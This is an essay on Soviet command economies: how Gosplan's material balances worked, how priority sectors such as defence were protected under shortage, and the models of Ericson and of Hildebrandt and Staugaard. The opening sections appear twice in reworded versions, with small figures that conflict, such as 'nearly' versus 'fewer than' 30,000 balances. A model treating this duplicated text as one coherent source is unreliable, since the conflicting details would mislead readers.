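# Command Economies: Narrow Priority Projects, Broad Provision and the Seizure of Power

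## What a command economy is and what is being compared

In a command economy, the state owns most productive assets and allocates goods mainly by orders rather than prices. The Soviet Union built the fullest example in the 1930s and kept its basic design until the reforms of the late 1980s broke it apart. In October 1957 that economy put the first artificial satellite into orbit, while its citizens queued for ordinary goods that shops could not keep in stock. This contrast lasted for decades. History on the Net recounts that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, remarked that the system could send rockets to Venus but could not make good household appliances. By then the Soviet Union was short of steel and fuel, even though it produced more of both than any other country.

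The satellite was a priority project, which has one or a few goals that the leadership protects even when this leaves fewer resources for other uses. Keeping the shops stocked is part of broad provision, which means supplying a whole population with many varied goods and services of acceptable quality, year after year. The same institutions built the rockets and supplied the shops, so neither result alone proves that planning works or fails. An explanation has to start with how those institutions ran.

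The phrase "command economy" translates the German *Befehlswirtschaft*, which writers first applied to the Nazi economy. According to Ericson's encyclopedia entry *Command Economy*, scholars have since used it for the Soviet Union above all, but also for the American war administration of 1942–46 and even for Inca production in the Andes. Ericson treats the physical rationing of materials and equipment as the defining institution. A Soviet truck factory needed an allocation to get steel, even if it had the money, and within state industry money was mostly used for keeping accounts. But even the Soviet state never commanded everything. Households earned wages and spent them in shops, at prices that officials had fixed.

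### From the Politburo to the factory

On paper, the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, set the goals for the year, and the State Planning Committee, Gosplan, turned them into figures. Linz's *Material Balances* divides this work into three stages. Gosplan first sent down "control figures", provisional output targets that reflected the leadership's priorities. Enterprises replied with lists of the inputs they would need. Gosplan then compared total needs with total supplies for each good and adjusted the quantities until they matched. The ministries stood between Gosplan and the factories, each in charge of a branch such as heavy industry, and broke the plan up into orders for their own enterprises. These orders contained the plan targets, which were the quantities or other indicators that a producer was told to reach and that its superiors used to judge its managers.

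A factory ordered to build trucks needs steel and tyres, so officials also had to direct deliveries. In the later Soviet decades, the state supply agency, Gossnab, did much of this work. The encyclopedia entry *Bureaucracy, Economic* describes Gossnab as an executive arm of Gosplan, working out the exact mix of goods within Gosplan's general allocations and running the warehouses that supplied the ministries. But by the late 1970s Gossnab handled only half of all rationed goods by value.

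The practice was much messier than this, at least under Stalin. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians found for the years up to 1953 after gaining access to the Soviet archives in the 1990s. Stalin and the Politburo held the power, although earlier textbooks had presented Gosplan as the body that directed the economy. Gregory and Harrison describe Gosplan as an agency with fifty specialists in 1925 and about 900 in the 1930s. It avoided detailed allocation where it could, and was useful to Stalin mainly because it reported honestly. In the 1930s, Stalin and the Politburo consistently set just three targets, for investment, grain collections and foreign exchange, and otherwise intervened as they saw fit.

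Almost every plan in the ministries' files is labelled "draft" or "preliminary". Researchers have located only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. An enterprise usually received a few output assignments halfway through the period they covered, and nearly any superior could change them afterwards. In 1946 the minister of the aviation industry complained that "it is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times". Early in 1933 the Politburo rejected a plan for distributing vehicles that its own transport committee had approved, tripled the Kazakhstan party committee's share and reserved 90 percent of the vehicles for the bodies that controlled farm producers.

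Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, studied the 1930s files of the two largest industrial ministries and found the planning process muddled. They revisit an earlier conclusion by the economist Eugène Zaleski, who had compared published plans with results. Zaleski held that party and state officials "resource managed" the Soviet economy, moving goods case by case after the plan was issued, rather than really planning it.

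If a senior official could overturn any plan, the Soviet ability to complete a favoured project such as the 1957 satellite probably owed little to good calculation and more to this power of override. Stalin's circle kept the power on purpose because it let them move resources at will. This explanation should be applied to the satellite with some caution, because the files supporting it stop four years before the launch and Gosplan's paperwork later grew far more elaborate, although officials could still override plans.

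### A material balance for steel

Gosplan's basic tool was the material balance, a sheet that sets the expected sources of one good against its expected uses. Linz gives the rule that current production, stocks and imports must together equal the needs of industry and households plus exports. Here is an invented balance for steel, in millions of tonnes.

| Sources | | Uses | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | Machine-building | 45 |
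| Stocks from last year | 5 | Construction | 25 |
| Imports | 5 | Coal mines and railways | 20 |
| | | Household goods | 15 |
| | | Exports | 5 |
| **Total** | **110** | **Total** | **110** |

Now suppose the leadership orders a rocket programme that needs 10 million tonnes of steel. Total uses rise to 120 million tonnes, and the planners have to make up the difference.

Planners could order more steel. In a simple example, each tonne of steel takes one tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for rails and pit machinery. Ten million extra tonnes of steel then need ten million tonnes of coal, which need another million tonnes of steel, and so on. The extra steel comes to 10 + 1 + 0.1 + …, or 10 ÷ 0.9, which is about 11.1 million tonnes, and the extra coal comes to the same. This changes the balances for both steel and coal, and also those for the wagons that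 carry the coal and the electricity that the furnaces use. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), quoting the economist Alec Nove, traces a similar chain from a decision to expand oil output, through pipe and railway lines to steel, ore, coking coal and building materials, and back to more oil. Nove concludes that planners never complete the process.

Planners could also leave production alone and cut another use of steel. Taking 10 million tonnes from machine-building balances the sheet for steel but unbalances the sheets for machine tools, tractors and mining equipment, whose own users then fall short. Taking it from household goods, which drop from 15 million tonnes to 5 million, also balances the sheet for steel but causes few further shortages, because no factory needs saucepans to meet its target. So whatever the leadership wanted, cutting consumer goods was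 the easiest way to balance the plan. Linz reports that planners used a priority system to steer shortages towards the sectors closest to consumers.

The other difficulty was the number of balances. According to Gregory and Harrison, Gosplan's most comprehensive balances in the early 1930s covered thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. The annual plan later involved balances for nearly 30,000 goods, according to Merchants and Mechanics, in an economy with about 12 million identifiable products. The remaining products were either grouped into aggregates or left out of the balances. With so much to reconcile, planners looked for any set of figures that added up rather than for the best use of materials such as steel.

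A balance that adds up can still fail, because it depends on norms, the planners' estimates of how much input each unit of output uses. Weitzman, in *Material Balances Under Uncertainty*, reduces the matter to one line. Lump all industry into basic materials, with planned output *I*, and final products, with planned output *F*. Let *R* be the reserve of materials in the warehouses and *m* the norm. The plan is feasible if

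*I* + *R* ≥ *m* (*I* + *F*).

With *I* and *F* both at 50, a reserve of 3 and a norm of 0.5, industry needs 50 units of materials and has 53. If the true figure is 0.55, industry needs 55 and is 2 short, even though every manager has obeyed every order. Some factories will then stand partly idle until planners add capacity for materials in the next plan. Weitzman writes that, in the meantime, officials ration the available materials in favour of the most important users, and the non-priority sectors bear most of the shortage.

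The priority sector is the part of the economy whose targets planners meet first, whatever happens elsewhere. The residual sector receives what is left and absorbs unexpected shortfalls. Soviet planners deliberately set targets high relative to capacity. This left little slack, meaning spare capacity, stocks or labour that they could move when something went wrong, so shortfalls were routine. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this kind of system a shortage economy, one in which buyers chronically cannot obtain goods at official prices and sellers have more power than buyers.

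Economists have raised two general objections to planning that matter for the cases ahead. The first concerns information. Knowledge of what a particular workshop can do, or what a particular household wants, is scattered and keeps changing, and officials lose most of it when they combine it into totals. The second concerns incentives. Linz notes that bonuses for fulfilling the output target could reach 60 percent of the monthly wage, so managers understated their capacity and ordered more inputs than they needed. They also avoided beating the target by much, because planners based next year's target on this year's result, which Weitzman calls the ratchet principle. These problems don't make it impossible to build one rocket, but they get worse as the number of different things to be decided grows, and broad provision requires decisions about a very large number of them.

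### Three claims about command

People who argue from the Soviet record tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

1. Command can concentrate resources on a chosen goal.
2. Command reaches a narrow goal efficiently, that is, without giving up more of other things than necessary.
3. Command reaches a narrow goal better than market states do.

The claim about concentration requires only that resources moved on a large scale to where the leadership sent them, and that the goal was then achieved. The evidence for this is strong. Gregory and Harrison cite estimates by the economist Abram Bergson that Soviet national product doubled between 1928 and 1937 while real investment quadrupled, which was possible only because the state held private consumption down so hard. But there were limits. The Politburo cut planned investment in 1933 and again in 1937, and Gregory and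 Harrison think Stalin constantly monitored workers' supplies because he feared the workers would slow down or revolt.

A satellite in orbit is not evidence of efficiency. Judging efficiency requires the project's full cost, including what other sectors lost to it, and an estimate of how little it could have cost. Ericson's *The Demise of the Soviet Union* (2019) describes the system as effective at large, quantifiable goals so important that cost could be no barrier, but deeply inefficient in everything it accomplished, including those goals. This is hard to check because Soviet prices were accounting units that did not reflect scarcity, so a project's budget in roubles is a poor guide to what was given up for it. Historians have to count engineers, tonnes of steel and lost consumption instead, and the records for these are patchy.

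The comparison with market states is the hardest to make properly, and I suspect the most often assumed.

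## What a command economy is and what is being compared

In a command economy, the state owns most productive assets and allocates goods mainly by orders rather than prices. The Soviet Union built the fullest example in the 1930s and kept its basic design until reforms dismantled it in the late 1980s. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit, while its citizens queued for ordinary goods that shops could not keep in stock. The contrast persisted for decades. History on the Net recounts that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, remarked that the system could send rockets to Venus but could not make good household appliances. By then the country was short of steel and fuel, even though it produced more of both than any other country.

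The satellite was a priority project, which is an undertaking with one or a few goals that the leadership protects at the expense of other uses of resources. Keeping the shops stocked is part of broad provision, which means supplying a whole population with many varied goods and services of acceptable quality, year after year. The same institutions were responsible for both the rockets and the shops, so neither result alone proves that planning works or that it fails. An explanation of the two results has to start with how those institutions ran.

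The phrase "command economy" translates the German *Befehlswirtschaft*, which writers first applied to the Nazi economy. According to Ericson's encyclopedia entry *Command Economy*, scholars have since used it mainly for the Soviet Union, but also for the American war administration of 1942–46 and even for Inca production in the Andes. Ericson treats the physical rationing of materials and equipment as the defining institution. A Soviet truck factory needed an allocation to get steel, even if it had the money, and within state industry money served mainly for accounting. The state did not command everything, since households earned wages and spent them in shops, though at prices that officials had largely fixed.

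### From the Politburo to the factory

On paper, the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, set the goals for the year, and the State Planning Committee, Gosplan, turned them into figures. Linz, in *Material Balances*, divides the work into three stages. Gosplan first sent "control figures", provisional output targets reflecting the leadership's priorities, down the hierarchy. Enterprises answered with lists of the inputs they would need. Gosplan then compared total needs with total supplies, good by good, and adjusted the quantities until they matched. The ministries, each in charge of a branch such as heavy industry, stood between Gosplan and the factories and broke the plan up into orders for their own enterprises. These orders contained the plan targets, the quantities or other indicators that superiors told a producer to reach and used to judge its managers.

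A factory ordered to build trucks needs steel and tyres, so somebody also had to direct the deliveries. In the later Soviet decades, Gossnab, the state supply agency, did much of this work. The encyclopedia entry *Bureaucracy, Economic* describes Gossnab as an executive arm of Gosplan that worked out the exact assortments within Gosplan's general allocations and ran the warehouses that supplied the ministries. But by the late 1970s, Gossnab handled only half of all rationed goods by value.

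Practice was much messier than this, at least under Stalin. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what historians learned about the years up to 1953 after they gained access to the Soviet archives in the 1990s. It describes Gosplan as an agency with fifty specialists in 1925 and about 900 in the 1930s, which avoided detailed allocation where it could and was useful to Stalin mainly because it reported honestly. Earlier textbooks had presented Gosplan as having real executive power over allocation, but Stalin and the Politburo held that power. In the 1930s they consistently set just three targets, for investment, grain collections and foreign exchange, and otherwise intervened as they saw fit.

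Almost all the plans in the Soviet ministries' files are labelled "draft" or "preliminary". Researchers have found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. An enterprise usually received a few output targets halfway through the period they covered, and nearly any superior could change them afterwards. In 1946 the minister of the aviation industry complained, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times." Even the Politburo overrode plans. For the first quarter of 1933, it rejected a plan for distributing vehicles that its own transport committee had approved. It tripled the share of the party committee in Kazakhstan and reserved 90 percent of the vehicles for the bodies that controlled farm producers.

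Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, studied the 1930s files of the two largest industrial ministries. They found the files muddled and suspected that the participants had found the process just as confusing. They revisit an earlier conclusion by the economist Eugène Zaleski, who compared published plans with results. Zaleski held that the Soviet economy was not really planned at all, and that party and state officials managed resources case by case once the plan was issued.

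If a senior official could overturn any plan, the Soviet ability to push through a favoured project such as the satellite probably owed little to good calculation and more to the power to override plans. Stalin's circle deliberately kept that power because it let them move resources at will. The inference is somewhat uncertain for the satellite because the survey of the files stops four years before the 1957 launch, and Gosplan's balances became far more extensive than they were in the 1930s.

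### A material balance for steel

Gosplan's basic tool was the material balance, a sheet that compares the expected sources of one good with its expected uses. Linz gives the rule that current production plus stocks plus imports must equal industry's needs plus households' needs plus exports. Here is an invented balance for steel, in millions of tonnes.

| Sources | | Uses | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 100 | Machine-building | 45 |
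| Stocks from last year | 5 | Construction | 25 |
| Imports | 5 | Coal mines and railways | 20 |
| | | Household goods | 15 |
| | | Exports | 5 |
| Total | 110 | Total | 110 |

If the leadership then orders a rocket programme that takes 10 million tonnes of steel, total uses rise to 120 million tonnes, and the planners have to cover the shortfall.

The planners could order more steel. Suppose each tonne of steel takes one tonne of coal, and each tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for rails and pit machinery. Ten extra tonnes of steel then need ten tonnes of coal, which need one more tonne of steel, which needs one more tonne of coal, and so on. The rocket programme's 10 million tonnes therefore require 10 + 1 + 0.1 + …, or 10 ÷ 0.9, which is about 11.1 million tonnes of extra steel, and the same amount of extra coal. This changes the balances for both steel and coal. The coal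 also needs wagons and the furnaces need electricity, which have their own balances. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017), quoting the economist Alec Nove, follows a similar chain from a decision to expand oil output, through pipe and railway lines to steel, ore, coking coal and building materials, and back to more oil. Nove concludes that planners never complete the process.

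Planners could also leave production alone and cut another use of steel. Taking 10 million tonnes from machine-building balances the sheet for steel but unbalances those for machine tools, tractors and mining equipment, leaving the users of these goods short. Cutting household goods from 15 million tonnes to 5 million also balances the sheet for steel, but it causes few further shortages because no factory needs saucepans to meet its target. Cutting consumer goods was therefore the easiest way to balance the figures, whatever the leadership wanted. Linz reports that planners did use a priority system to steer shortages towards the sectors closest to consumers.

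The other difficulty was the number of balances. Gregory and Harrison note that in the early 1930s Gosplan's most comprehensive balances covered thirty raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. According to *Merchants and Mechanics*, an annual plan later included balances for fewer than 30,000 goods, in an economy with 12 million identifiable products. The other products were either counted within an aggregate or left out of the balances. With so many balances to prepare, planners had little time to ask how best to use steel. The economist Gregory Grossman, quoted in *Command Economy*, thought their overwhelming concern was to make the two sides of each balance equal by the quickest procedure.

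A balance that adds up can still fail, because it depends on norms, the planners' estimates of how much input each unit of output uses. Weitzman, in *Material Balances Under Uncertainty*, reduces the matter to one line. Lump all industry into basic materials, with planned output *I*, and final products, with planned output *F*. Let *R* be the reserve of materials in the warehouses and *m* the norm. The planners try to make sure that

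*I* + *R* ≥ *m* (*I* + *F*).

With *I* and *F* both at 50, a reserve of 3 and a norm of 0.5, industry needs 50 units of materials and has 53. If the true figure is 0.55, industry needs 55 and is 2 short, even though every manager has obeyed every order. Some capacity will stand idle until a later plan raises the output of materials. Weitzman writes that officials meanwhile ration materials in favour of the most important users, and the shortage falls mainly on the non-priority sectors.

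The priority sector is the part of the economy whose targets officials meet first, whatever happens elsewhere. The residual sector receives what is left and absorbs unexpected shortfalls. Shortfalls were routine in the Soviet Union because planners deliberately set targets high relative to capacity, which left little slack (spare capacity, stocks or labour that they could move when something went wrong). The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this kind of system a shortage economy, in which buyers chronically cannot obtain goods at official prices and sellers have more bargaining power than buyers.

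Economists have raised two general objections to planning. The first concerns information. Knowledge of what a particular workshop can do or what a particular household wants is scattered and keeps changing, and most of it is lost when officials add it up into aggregates. The second concerns incentives. Linz notes that bonuses for fulfilling the output target could reach 60 percent of the monthly wage, so managers understated their capacity and ordered more inputs than they needed. They also avoided beating the target by much, because planners based next year's target on this year's result, a practice Weitzman calls the ratchet principle. These problems don't make it impossible to build one rocket, but both get worse as the number of different things to decide grows, and broad provision involves a very large number of them.

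### Three claims about command

Arguments from the Soviet record tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence:

1. Command can concentrate resources on a chosen goal.
2. Command reaches a narrow goal efficiently, that is, without giving up more of other things than necessary.
3. Command reaches a narrow goal better than market states do.

To support the claim about concentration, it is enough to show that the leadership moved resources where it wanted them on a large scale and then achieved its goal. The evidence for this is strong. Gregory and Harrison cite estimates by the economist Abram Bergson that Soviet national product doubled between 1928 and 1937 while real investment quadrupled, which the state made possible by severely restricting private consumption. Even so, there were limits. The Politburo cut its investment budget in 1933 and again in 1937, and Gregory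 and Harrison think Stalin constantly monitored workers' supplies because he feared a revolt.

Putting a satellite in orbit does not show that a project was efficient. Judging efficiency requires the project's full cost, including whatever other sectors lost to it, and some idea of the lowest cost at which anyone could have done the same thing. Ericson's *The Demise of the Soviet Union* (2019) distinguishes efficiency from effectiveness. It argues that the Soviet system was effective at large, quantifiable goals so important that cost could not be a barrier, but deeply inefficient in everything it accomplished, including those goals. This inefficiency is hard to measure because Soviet prices were accounting units that did not reflect scarcity, so a project's budget in roubles is a poor guide to what was given up for it. Historians have to count engineers, tonnes of steel and lost consumption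 instead.

The comparison with market states is the hardest to make properly. Ericson cites an estimate that the Soviet Union built military power to challenge the United States on an economic base only 22 to 33 percent as large. Soviet leaders could have done this by devoting a much larger share of output to arms, which required only the ability to concentrate resources, so the estimate doesn't show that command gets more from the same resources. Testing that would require comparing what each side achieved with equal resources, on the same goal and under similar urgency.

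Governments of market economies also give orders when they need something quickly. During the Second World War, Washington ran enough of the American economy by administrative order for scholars to class it with Stalin's as a command economy. A permanent command economy should therefore be compared with a market economy whose government gives orders when it wants something badly enough and otherwise leaves most goods to prices. No great power of the period left its bombs and rockets entirely to the market, though a country that did would have been easier for a command economy to outperform.

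### Which projects to count

We could learn little about how often such projects succeed even from perfect evidence about the satellite, because people remember it for having succeeded. The Soviet state controlled what its citizens and foreigners could learn about other projects, so an expensive failure could stay secret for decades. Gregory and Harrison report that between 1930 and 1941 the state published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones, over 5,000 of which were known to only a handful of people.

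The word "priority" can also hide failures. When a favoured project collapses, observers can easily decide afterwards that the leadership never really backed it, and by that reasoning priority projects succeed by definition. Gorbachev's comparison of rockets and appliances has a milder version of the same fault, since it compares the best thing the system made with its ordinary products. Most economies would look lopsided by that measure, though not nearly as lopsided as the Soviet one.

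A fair test would start with all the goals that leaders backed at the outset and follow each one to the end. For the 1930s, the Politburo's itemised "title lists" of approved construction projects, including dams, blast furnaces, railways and canals, come close to the list this test needs. A historian who traced every entry could calculate a success rate. Where nobody has done that, the sample should at least include known failures alongside the satellite, such as the Soviet attempt to land a crew on the Moon and China's steel campaign of 1958–60, which Mao personally backed.

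## How a priority is protected when supplies fall short

Supplies regularly fell short of Soviet plans, so a project's rank mattered most after the plan was issued, when steel or wagons failed to arrive and an official had to choose who would go without. *Priority, Duality, and Penetration in the Soviet Command Economy* (Ericson, 1988), a study for the American research institute RAND, presents a small mathematical model of that choice. The model depends on distinguishing two meanings of "priority".

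While leaders are drawing up a plan, they give a priority heavy weight among their goals. They may want tanks far more than housing, but they stop adding tanks when another one would mean giving up too much housing. Once the plan is in force, the priority becomes a constraint. Subordinates must produce the planned number of tanks, almost regardless of what else they have to give up. Nobody asks a steelworks manager to decide whether the last tank is worth the refrigerators that could be made with the same steel.

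Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, makes a similar distinction and adds that a sector can be allocated plenty of resources but lack the power to make suppliers deliver them. His example is the West Siberian gas fields, which received enormous investment. Becker (1986), in *Soviet Central Decisionmaking and Economic Growth*, describes the gas campaign of the early 1980s as a quasi-military operation without a commanding officer or a consistent war plan. The campaign still moved huge volumes of gas across the country in record time, so weak enforcement did not make this well-funded project fail, though Becker thinks its other costs were high.

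Weapons producers had both resources and officials to enforce their priority. The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian) oversaw hundreds of weapons projects from applied research to the start of factory production, and could give orders across ministries. Becker found almost no civilian equivalent. Alexander recounts that local Party secretaries took supplies from civilian plants for military ones and hunted for trucks to move them, while military inspectors could reject bad components. Becker thinks the system worked well for weapons because officials at every level took it for granted that weapons came first.

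### Ericson's model

The model has two sectors. Sector 2 is heavy industry and defence, and sector 1 is everything else, which for short can be called civilian. Each sector has a gross output, *x*, and a net output, *y*. Net output is the production left for final use after subtracting what industries use up in supplying one another. In slightly simplified notation, the officials who carry out the plan solve this problem:

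maximise *y*₁, subject to

- *y*₂ ≥ *D*
- *y* = (*I* − *A*)*x*
- *l*₁*x*₁ + *l*₂*x*₂ ≤ *L*
- *x*₁ ≤ *k*₁ and *x*₂ ≤ *k*₂

*D* is the defence target. *A* is a table of input needs, in which the entry *a*₂₁, for example, is the quantity of heavy goods that one unit of civilian output uses up. *I* is the identity matrix, so the second line is shorthand for two subtractions:

*y*₁ = *x*₁ − *a*₁₁*x*₁ − *a*₁₂*x*₂

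*y*₂ = *x*₂ − *a*₂₁*x*₁ − *a*₂₂*x*₂

*L* is the labour available, *l*₁ and *l*₂ are the labour needed per unit of each output, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the most of each output that existing factories can produce. The labour and input needs vary unpredictably, while *D* stays at the level the leaders set. Officials therefore want as much civilian output as possible, but only after they have covered defence.

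As an invented example, suppose that producing a unit of civilian goods uses up 0.1 units of civilian goods and 0.3 of heavy goods, and producing a unit of heavy goods uses up 0.2 of each. Each unit of either takes one unit of labour, 100 units of labour are available, and the factories have spare capacity. If *D* is 20, the best solution is to produce about 54.5 units of civilian goods and 45.5 of heavy goods. Heavy industry uses about 9 of the heavy goods and civilian factories use about 16, which leaves exactly 20 for defence. After both industries have used the civilian goods they need, 40 units of those remain.

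Now let labour become less productive, so that the workforce does only as much as 80 units did before.

| Defence target *D* | Civilian net output with 100 units of labour | Civilian net output with 80 units | Civilian loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 28 | 30% |
| 40 | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 50 | 10 | none: the target is out of reach | – |

In this example, a unit of net output of either kind takes 5/3 units of labour, including the labour in its inputs. A workforce of 100 can therefore supply 60 units of net output, and a workforce of 80 can supply 48. Civilians bear the whole loss of 12 units, whatever the target *D* is. This is 30% of the 40 units they had when *D* is 20, but 60% of the 20 units they had when *D* is 40.

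With *D* at 50, the plan works in a normal year but fails after the shock, because the whole economy can then supply only 48 units, even if civilians get nothing. This is true whether the 50 units belong to one project or to five projects of 10. A state that wants to meet its protected targets in bad years has to keep their total well below what it could supply in good years, so it can't protect many large targets.

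Ericson's appendix includes a minimum civilian output that leaders think necessary for political stability, which further lowers the largest target that can be met after the shock. If civilians in the example must have at least 10 units, that target is 38.

### Spare capacity and its costs

In Ericson's model, planners who expect shocks build enough capacity to meet the target in the worst case they consider likely, so some of it stands idle in ordinary years.

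This example keeps the earlier input needs but assumes that labour is ample and civilian factories can produce at most 40 units, gross. With *D* at 20, heavy industry must produce 40: 8 for itself, 12 for the civilian factories and 20 for defence. The next year, each unit of civilian output needs 0.4 units of heavy goods instead of 0.3, perhaps because the coal is poor or the machines keep breaking. Heavy industry now has to produce 45 to keep civilian factories at full output and meet the defence target. If planners have built that much capacity, civilian net output falls only from 28 to 27. If they have built just 40, they can still meet the defence target, but they have to close a quarter of civilian production to release the heavy goods, and civilian net output falls to 19. Reserve capacity in heavy industry therefore also protects consumers, but it ties up capital that could have been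 used elsewhere.

Ericson reasons that any slack Soviet planners left should have been in the priority sector. He also predicts from the model that priority producers should come closer to their plans than other producers, and that their supplies should fluctuate less. Their mix of inputs should bear little relation to what those inputs are worth elsewhere. They should also get less output from each unit of labour and capital, after allowing for the better quality of what they receive, because they keep extra capacity and specialised inputs on hand for emergencies.

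Ericson states the prediction about productivity more cautiously than the others. He bases part of his case for it on factories that could switch quickly between civilian and military goods. These factories needed wider aisles, dual-purpose equipment and more administrative staff, and a plant ready for several jobs does each at a higher cost than a specialised one. This readiness might be very valuable in a war scare, but in other years it is an expense that no count of missed weapons targets includes.

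A weapons plant that meets its target every year by taking steel from a tractor factory looks well run, because the loss appears in the tractor factory's results. Ericson concludes that people inside the military sector could not see much of its waste.

He did not test this statistically. He calls the models "extreme and unrealistic" and says they are not meant for forecasting, but he thinks their predictions fit much of what was known about the Soviet Union. Steady priority output follows almost directly from assuming that officials always meet *D*, so observing it shows little more than that the assumption was roughly right. Idle capacity in weapons plants would be stronger evidence for the models, since someone who knew only that Soviet plans were overambitious would probably have expected those plants to run at full capacity.

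### Managers with other priorities

In Ericson's model, all officials follow the leadership's ranking. Real Soviet managers had their own targets to meet, and their enterprises used fixers, called *tolkachi*, to find scarce inputs, often by semi-legal or illegal means. In *The Changing Soviet Priority Economy* (1991), Hildebrandt and Staugaard simulated what happens when the fixers' deals conflict with the leadership's orders.

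The simulation models an invented economy with four sectors: light industry, heavy industry, defence and infrastructure (such as transport). Infrastructure produces 15 units and sends 5 to each of the other sectors. If everything goes to plan, the economy ends up with 50 units of consumption, 30 of investment and 20 of defence. The simulation then removes one unit of infrastructure and compares three ways of sharing out the remaining 14.

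| | Consumption | Investment | Defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Leadership's ranking, defence first | 38 | 33 | 20 | 91 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 46.7 | 28 | 18.7 | 93.3 |
| Fixers bid for supplies | 50 | 31 | 16 | 97 |

Under the leadership's ranking, light industry loses the whole missing unit of infrastructure. It makes 12 units of goods with each unit of infrastructure, so consumption falls by 12, almost a quarter, although infrastructure has shrunk by only a fifteenth. About a tenth of the workforce is idle. Heavy industry, which ranks second, still runs at full output. Light industry can no longer use everything heavy industry delivers to it, so the surplus goes into investment, which exceeds its target.

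If the fixers had bid for the scarce infrastructure, defence would have gone short. It makes only 4 units of goods with each unit of infrastructure, so its fixer can't bid as much as light industry's. Hildebrandt and Staugaard call the ranking that bidding produces "endogenous", because it comes from how much each industry's output depends on the missing input, and the leadership's ranking "exogenous". Enforcing the leadership's ranking instead yields 4 more units of defence and 2 more of investment, but 12 fewer of consumption.

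The two rankings sometimes agree. If labour is the scarce input, the defence fixer can offer twice as much per worker as light industry's fixer, so light industry goes short under either system and the leadership's ranking causes no extra loss. The loss from a priority therefore depends on which input is scarce. Soviet leaders kept roughly the same ranking for years, whichever input was scarce.

Both systems also operated at once. Hildebrandt and Staugaard simulate this by cutting the capacity of infrastructure and heavy industry together. Light industry's fixers obtain all the infrastructure they want, while officials still distribute heavy goods by rank. Light industry then has transport it can't use, because it lacks the machinery and materials to go with it, and defence lacks transport. In this simulation, enforcing the ranking for only some inputs produces no more defence output than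 letting the fixers settle everything, and total output is lower.

These effect sizes aren't estimates for the Soviet Union. The numbers are illustrative and cover a single period, with no stocks or imports. Every industry combines its inputs in fixed proportions, so one missing input idles all the others, whereas a real manager could often find a substitute. These simplifications probably exaggerate the damage from a short interruption. But the simulation also leaves out the possibility that workers slow down when the shops are empty, which would increase the damage. In the worked example above, civilians lose another 0.6 units of output for each unit of labour lost, so if a shortage reduced effort, the lost output could make the shortage worse.

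The ranking is also an assumption. Hildebrandt and Staugaard put heavy industry, and with it investment, above consumption. But they also reproduce a list of supply priorities for 1967 from Gossnab's journal, which puts military production first, current industrial production second, consumption third and construction last. If officials followed that list, some of the shortages that the simulation assigns to consumers fell on new building sites instead. Hildebrandt and Staugaard also expect that after a very severe shock the leadership would have accepted small cuts in defence to avoid disaster elsewhere, but their simulation doesn't include this.

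Economists still have trouble choosing such rules. *Simultaneous supply and demand constraints in input-output networks* (2021) models the Covid-19 shock in Germany, Italy and Spain and compares four ways industries might ration scarce output, including equal shares and serving the largest customers first. According to the paper, evidence on how firms actually ration is hard to find, so modellers often pick a rule ad hoc.

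### Too many priorities

Priority in receiving supplies is valuable only while few have it, but everyone competing for supplies has a reason to want it. Becker reports that Soviet ministries kept trying to get their inputs onto the priority lists, while central planners resisted what he calls the "debasement of priority coinage". In the 1970s and 1980s, the national plans included special "target programmes", such as the Baikal–Amur railway in eastern Siberia. Hildebrandt and Staugaard cite a Soviet economist's estimate that these could take up to a quarter of the resources meant for developing the economy. The economist thought that favouring a larger share would defeat the purpose, which was to solve a few very urgent problems.

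Gorbachev's reformers met the problem again in the late 1980s. They intended to let enterprises sell more of their output freely and reserve compulsory "state orders" for the most important needs. Because a state order came with priority supplies, many managers sought as many as they could get. Alec Nove, whom Hildebrandt and Staugaard quote, feared that this pressure from below could preserve much of the old system.

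The best-documented case is the United States during the Second World War. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how government agencies rated military contracts by importance, with A-1 at the top. Officials could be blamed if a contract they had rated low ran late, so they gave A-1 to nearly everything, and contractors passed the rating on to their own suppliers. Soon an A-1 rating was only a "hunting license" that let a contractor look for materials without guaranteeing any. In November 1941, the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones, up to AAA.

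In 1943 Washington replaced this with the Controlled Materials Plan, which gave each agency a fixed quantity of steel, copper and aluminium to divide among its contractors. Quantities are harder to inflate than ranks, because officials can hand out any number of top ratings, but if they promise more steel than the mills will make, they can find the shortfall by adding up the allocations before the steel runs out. Historians have often credited the plan with the surge in American arms production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff doubt this, because the country was already beginning to cut munitions production by the time the plan took effect. Their account is good evidence that rankings quickly lose their meaning, but much weaker evidence that the plan made a great difference.

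Soviet defence lost some of its priority from 1987, as Gorbachev's government gave the defence ministries a growing list of civilian tasks, including making equipment for food processing and light industry. Alexander found that the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) and the Party's defence officials were less able to put weapons first because they now had to push the civilian tasks through as well.

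### What a priority needs from the rest of the economy

Priority can direct goods to a weapons plant only if someone has made them. Ericson models two kinds of military sector, which differ in how much they depend on production in other sectors. The first is nearly self-contained, making its own steel, components and machine tools and competing with civilians for little besides workers and raw materials. In the second, which he calls the "penetration" model, the military sector assembles its weapons from the output of every sector. The worked example lies somewhere between the two. Supplying 20 units to defence would take about 6 units of civilian production even if civilians received nothing, because heavy industry uses civilian goods.

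In the penetration model, defence planners first choose the cheapest set of goods that will meet *D*, at official prices, and the rest of the economy shares what remains. This adds waste if the official price of heavy goods is too low, as Ericson believes it was, because the military then uses too many of them and civilians lose more than the target required. Trouble in any industry can also threaten the target. Officials then have to change many civilian plans to meet it, and each intervention disrupts factories unconnected to the original trouble.

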